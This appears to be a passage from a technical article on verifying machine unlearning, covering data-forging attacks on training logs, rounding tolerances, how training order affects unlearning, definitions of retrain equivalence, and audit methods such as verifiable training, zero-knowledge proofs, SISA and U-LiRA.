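In the averaging example, the weight reveals nothing about the 2, so if the concern is privacy, it is reasonable to feel that there is nothing left to delete. Thudi and colleagues suggest that a model that could have come from other data may reveal less about the data it was trained on. But whether a model reveals someone's data is a separate question from whether its owner used them, and you can't answer the second from the weights.

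The mathematical argument relies on averaging. Let σ² be the variance of the update that a single random example produces, added up over all the weights, and let b be the number of examples in a batch. The probability that the batch's update differs from the average update by ε or more is at most

σ² / (bε²)

This goes to zero as b grows, so two large batches from the same source will produce almost the same update. Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that, for any tolerance above zero, there are datasets that an entirely different dataset can replace at every step. The proof doesn't show that the data behind a particular model are replaceable, or what could replace them. The batches may also have to be enormous. With σ = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the formula gives no guarantee unless a batch contains more than a trillion examples.

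### How close can the match be?

Both the proof and a practical audit need a tolerance. Rounding differences build up over a training run, as they did in the 24 identically seeded runs of Dufour and colleagues, so an auditor who repeats the whole run may get noticeably different weights. Checking a training log one step at a time is more reliable. The auditor loads a saved checkpoint, repeats the next step with the recorded batch, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. A false log could pass only if its errors were no larger than those the auditor accepts as rounding.

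Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small classifier of handwritten digits and found substitutes with an error of about 10⁻⁶ per step for batches of 1,000 pictures. They didn't measure the size of ordinary rounding differences. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured it on four small networks in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. When they repeated a step on the same type of graphics processor with deterministic settings, the weights matched exactly. Otherwise, the weights differed by about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

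Known substitutes for a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times the largest rounding difference in 32-bit arithmetic, and about 100 times in bfloat16, a less precise format. Substitutes for a single example sometimes came close, and in bfloat16 some of their errors were no larger than rounding differences. But the errors varied widely during training, and a false log would need a good substitute every time the example appeared, which is normally once in every pass through the data.

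The auditor still has to choose the tolerance carefully. In one test by Suliman and colleagues, a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ suited one type of processor but would have rejected honest training on another, where the differences reached 10⁻⁶. A looser tolerance leaves more room for false logs.

Exact equality is harder still. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues write the problem as a system of linear equations. The system may have infinitely many solutions, but a solution must also be a valid example, with pixel values between 0 and 255 and a proper label. They conjecture that finding such a solution may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers.

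*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which only one set of examples could have produced a given training step. These conditions held at every checkpoint tested. In a talk on this work, Baluta proposed using it to settle copyright disputes over training data. Suliman and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only the existing ways of finding other examples that would produce the same step.

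Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, ask how much of the space of possible examples would work as a substitute for a given example. Under certain assumptions, the volume shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where ε is the tolerance, d is the number of values in an example, and r counts directions in which the example can change with little effect on the gradient. If d − r is 10, making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks this bound by a factor of 10 billion. A random example is therefore extremely unlikely to work. Dixit and colleagues infer that substitutes would have to look unusual, so that statistical tests could detect them, but this doesn't follow from the volume alone. The numbers within a millionth of 0.5 also occupy a tiny part of the interval from 0 to 1, and there is nothing unusual about them.

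These results help an auditor who has a complete training log, but someone who has only the finished model knows much less. One well-known attack tries to reconstruct training data from a network's weights by searching for data that satisfy certain equations. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) proves that if the real data don't span the whole input space, infinitely many other training sets satisfy the same equations, including some arbitrarily far from the real one. So later research has made false logs look harder to produce, but it hasn't shown that the final weights identify the training data.

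Finished models can still provide strong evidence that unlearning failed. In Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments, unlearned models recovered information about the deleted examples after further training without them, while the retrained model did not. If a model recovers nothing, the test may have missed remaining traces.

### The result can depend on the order of training

Language models usually go through several stages of training, each with its own data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that the order of these stages can affect the result of unlearning. They study "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. These methods are popular for language models because they don't need the rest of the training data.

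A model with one weight, f(x) = ax, shows how gradient ascent can widen the gap between two training runs. Suppose training on the same data in two different orders gives a = 1 and a = 1.1, and the example to forget is x = 1 with the correct answer 0. Gradient ascent increases the squared error, a². With a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies a by 1.1. After 25 steps the weights are 10.8 and 11.9, and the gap between them has grown from 0.1 to about 1.1.

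Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression with more weights than training examples. Two models learn the same two datasets in opposite orders and then undergo the same gradient ascent. After enough steps, the average squared difference between their predictions is at least

C · (1 + ρ)^(2t)

where t is the number of steps and C and ρ are positive constants. At most one of the two models can then be close to any given retrained model.

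The long-run result is less surprising than it sounds, because this kind of gradient ascent eventually ruins a model anyway, and in the example both weights grow without limit. Yu and colleagues therefore also tested whether the order matters after a small number of steps. They used five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with about 1 to 14 billion weights. They trained each model in four stages, which covered general instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied whether the refusals came first, second, third or last, and kept the other stages in the same order. They then tried to make the models unlearn the refusals with three local methods.

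In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the refusals were hardest to unlearn when the model had learned them last. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the model had learned the refusals first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. For the two largest models, the side effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy also differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders.

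The training order also affected how far the forgetting extended. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.2 3B unlearn one phrasing of a response. A paraphrase stayed likely for four of six training orders, but for the other two it also became unlikely.

Yu and colleagues did not retrain a model for comparison, so their experiments don't show which order came closest to a retrained model. They do show that the same unlearning method can produce very different models from the same data, and these can't all match a single reference. The result doesn't cover methods that use the retain set or prepare for deletions during the original training.

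### Which retrained model is the right reference?

For a model trained in stages, retraining could mean repeating the original stages in the same order without the forget set. Each training history then has its own retrained model as the reference. An unlearning method given only the current model and the forget set has no direct information about which reference to match.

Even with the order of the stages fixed, randomness in training means that retraining can produce many different models. The usual definition of exact unlearning therefore requires unlearning to produce models with the same probability distribution as retraining. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, uses this definition too, but treats it as equivalent to requiring that the unlearned model be one that retraining could produce. That requirement is much weaker,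 because a procedure that always returned the same retrained model would meet it and still have the wrong distribution.

The stronger definition also deals with the averaging example, because it requires a method to produce the right distribution for every dataset and deletion request it is meant to handle. Leaving the model alone gives the right answer when you delete 2 from 1, 2 and 3, but not when you delete it from 1, 2 and 6, where the average should rise from 3 to 3.5. Doing nothing is therefore not a valid unlearning method.

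Approximate versions of the definition allow a small discrepancy. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the following one. If P(S) is the probability that unlearning produces a model in some set S, and Q(S) is the same probability for retraining, then for every set S

P(S) ≤ e^ε · Q(S) + δ and Q(S) ≤ e^ε · P(S) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, for example, if retraining produces a given kind of model 10% of the time, unlearning must produce that kind between 9.0% and 11.1% of the time. According to the paper, agreement on a single number, such as the average error on one deleted example, does not show that this condition holds.

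The definition also limits an unlearned model's average error on the deleted data. If retrained models misclassify 20% of the deleted examples on average, then with the same ε and δ, an unlearned model can misclassify at most 22.1% on average. A developer who wants a 60% error would need an ε of at least ln 3, or about 1.1, which is a very loose guarantee.

No single finished model can show that a method meets this definition, just as a single roll can't show that a die is fair. Even many runs would give only an estimate.

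*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) mentions a still stronger requirement for data structures, under which the stored result must not depend on the order in which the remaining items arrived. The stage-trained language models of Yu and colleagues clearly don't meet it, but some simpler models do. In ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, the weights depend on the data only through sums. With one input and one weight, the formula is

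w = Σxy / (Σx² + γ)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Take the examples (x, y) = (1, 2) and (2, 2), with γ = 1. The sums are Σxy = 6 and Σx² = 5, so w = 6/6 = 1. To delete the first example, subtract its contributions of 2 and 1. This leaves w = 4/5 = 0.8, exactly what retraining on the second example gives.

*Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) applies this to an output layer on top of a large network whose other weights never change. Only one retrained output layer is correct, regardless of the order in which data arrive or leave. An inspector who has the retain set can recompute the layer and check for a match. But the layer depends on the data only through sums, so another dataset with the same sums would give the same weights, and a match doesn't prove which data the owner used. The method also doesn't remove anything from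 the large network.

### Moving the weights without changing predictions

An unlearned model can also be far from the original in weight space for reasons that have little to do with forgetting. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) uses this to protect privacy against an attacker who has the model from both before and after unlearning. Many unlearning methods take only small steps, so the difference between the two sets of weights is close to the gradient of the deleted examples. The attacker can use this difference to work out which examples the owner deleted, or even to reconstruct them.

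WARP is an addition to existing unlearning methods. Between unlearning steps, it moves the weights so that the deleted examples have smaller gradients and the model ends up farther from the original. Maheri and colleagues test two ways of doing this:

- The main version preserves predictions only on retained data. For each layer, it finds the directions that contain most of the variation in the layer's inputs on a batch of retained examples, then changes the weights only in the remaining directions.
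- The other version rescales neurons, which is an exact symmetry in a ReLU network.

A canonical form would undo the rescaling but not the main version, which changes the weights in directions that the retained examples don't use. For example, if a pixel is black in every picture of a dataset, changing the weights attached to it doesn't affect the output on those pictures but can affect it on others. When the outputs differ, the two networks compute different functions, so no exact symmetry connects them and alignment can't remove the whole distance.

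Maheri and colleagues added the main version to six unlearning methods for a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured how well an attacker with access to the weights could identify deleted examples. For Projected Gradient Unlearning, the attack's AUC fell from 0.659 to 0.533, which reduced its advantage over chance (0.5) by about 79%. The AUC fell much less for some other methods, from 0.721 to 0.705 for SalUn and from 0.938 to 0.907 for Bad Teacher.

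Maheri and colleagues also had an attacker try to reconstruct deleted pictures, this time with the rescaling version as the defence. In one test, the attacker knew about the rescaling and searched for the scale factors and the picture together. When the factors varied little, the attacker recovered part of the picture. When they varied a lot, the attack did no better than one that ignored the rescaling. Maheri and colleagues conclude that the defence is more than a reversible change of the weights. The test doesn't fully support this, because the attacker had to guess the factors by gradient descent. They did not test an attacker who first puts both models into a canonical form, which would remove the factors directly. They also did not test the main version against an attacker adapted to it in this way.

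A large distance between an unlearned model and its original is weak evidence that data were removed, since WARP increases that distance on purpose. A lower attack score could mean either that less information about the deleted examples remains or that the information is harder to find. According to Xue and colleagues, a dishonest provider can pass existing verification checks without removing the data's influence.

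### Evidence about the process

An inspector who can't establish a model's history from its weights can ask for evidence of how the owner produced it. A training log provides some evidence, but the owner writes it. Thudi and colleagues point out that earlier schemes for checking logs were designed to expose someone who had stolen a finished model and had no record of its training. A company that falsely claims to have unlearned data has the complete record of the original run, so it can more easily produce a plausible log.

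One remedy is to have an independent auditor repeat the training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) addresses the main technical obstacle, which is that different types of processor round differently. The trainer computes with more precision than the final result needs, rounds the intermediate results, and shares some of the rounding decisions with the auditor. If both get exactly the same numbers, the auditor doesn't have to allow for small differences.

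Another remedy is a cryptographic proof that the owner carried out a particular computation. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince an inspector of this without revealing the data or the model. It also includes protections against two known ways of substituting training records. Such proofs are hard to scale to large models.

Both approaches can establish that a specified algorithm turned a specified dataset into this model, which the weights alone can't. But they don't show where the dataset came from. Thudi and colleagues note that an owner could truthfully prove a computation that used substitute data, so an inspector also needs records of the data's origin. A second copy of the deleted record might also remain in the retain set under another name. And if training began from an existing model, the inspector needs to know what data that model was trained on.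 Zhu and colleagues' ancestry tests can help with this.

Repeating the training takes a lot of computation, but a company can plan for deletions. Xue and colleagues describe SISA, a method that divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers. To delete a record, the company retrains only the model whose part contained it. With 20 equal parts, retraining takes roughly a twentieth of the work, and an auditor would have correspondingly less to check.

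### What an honest developer can learn

A developer testing whether an unlearning method works is in a much better position than an outside inspector. The developer knows which data went into each model, has no reason to falsify the log, and can run both unlearning and retraining many times on a small network. Comparing the finished models can then expose a faulty method.

Maheri and colleagues use a test called U-LiRA that compares distributions instead of single models. For a given example, they train many models on the example and then make them unlearn it, and train many others that never see it. They record each model's confidence in the correct answer and fit a bell curve to each group. If the curves differ clearly, the unlearning method has left a detectable trace in the outputs. They trained 64 models and used ten forget sets with each, producing 640 unlearned models per method.

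A developer should also look at individual examples, because an average over the forget set can hide the people whose data are most exposed. In their results, the AUC for SalUn was 0.572 across all deleted examples, which is close to chance, but 0.910 for the 1% that the original model had memorised most strongly.

Weight comparisons can suggest what to investigate. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) examines the loss along paths between unlearned and retrained models, and concludes from the straight-line paths that most approximate unlearning methods work differently from retraining. A loss barrier on such a path can also come from unmatched neurons, so a developer should align the models before drawing that conclusion. The study also found that unlearned models connected by low-loss paths can differ substantially on privacy tests, so connectivity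 can't replace those tests.
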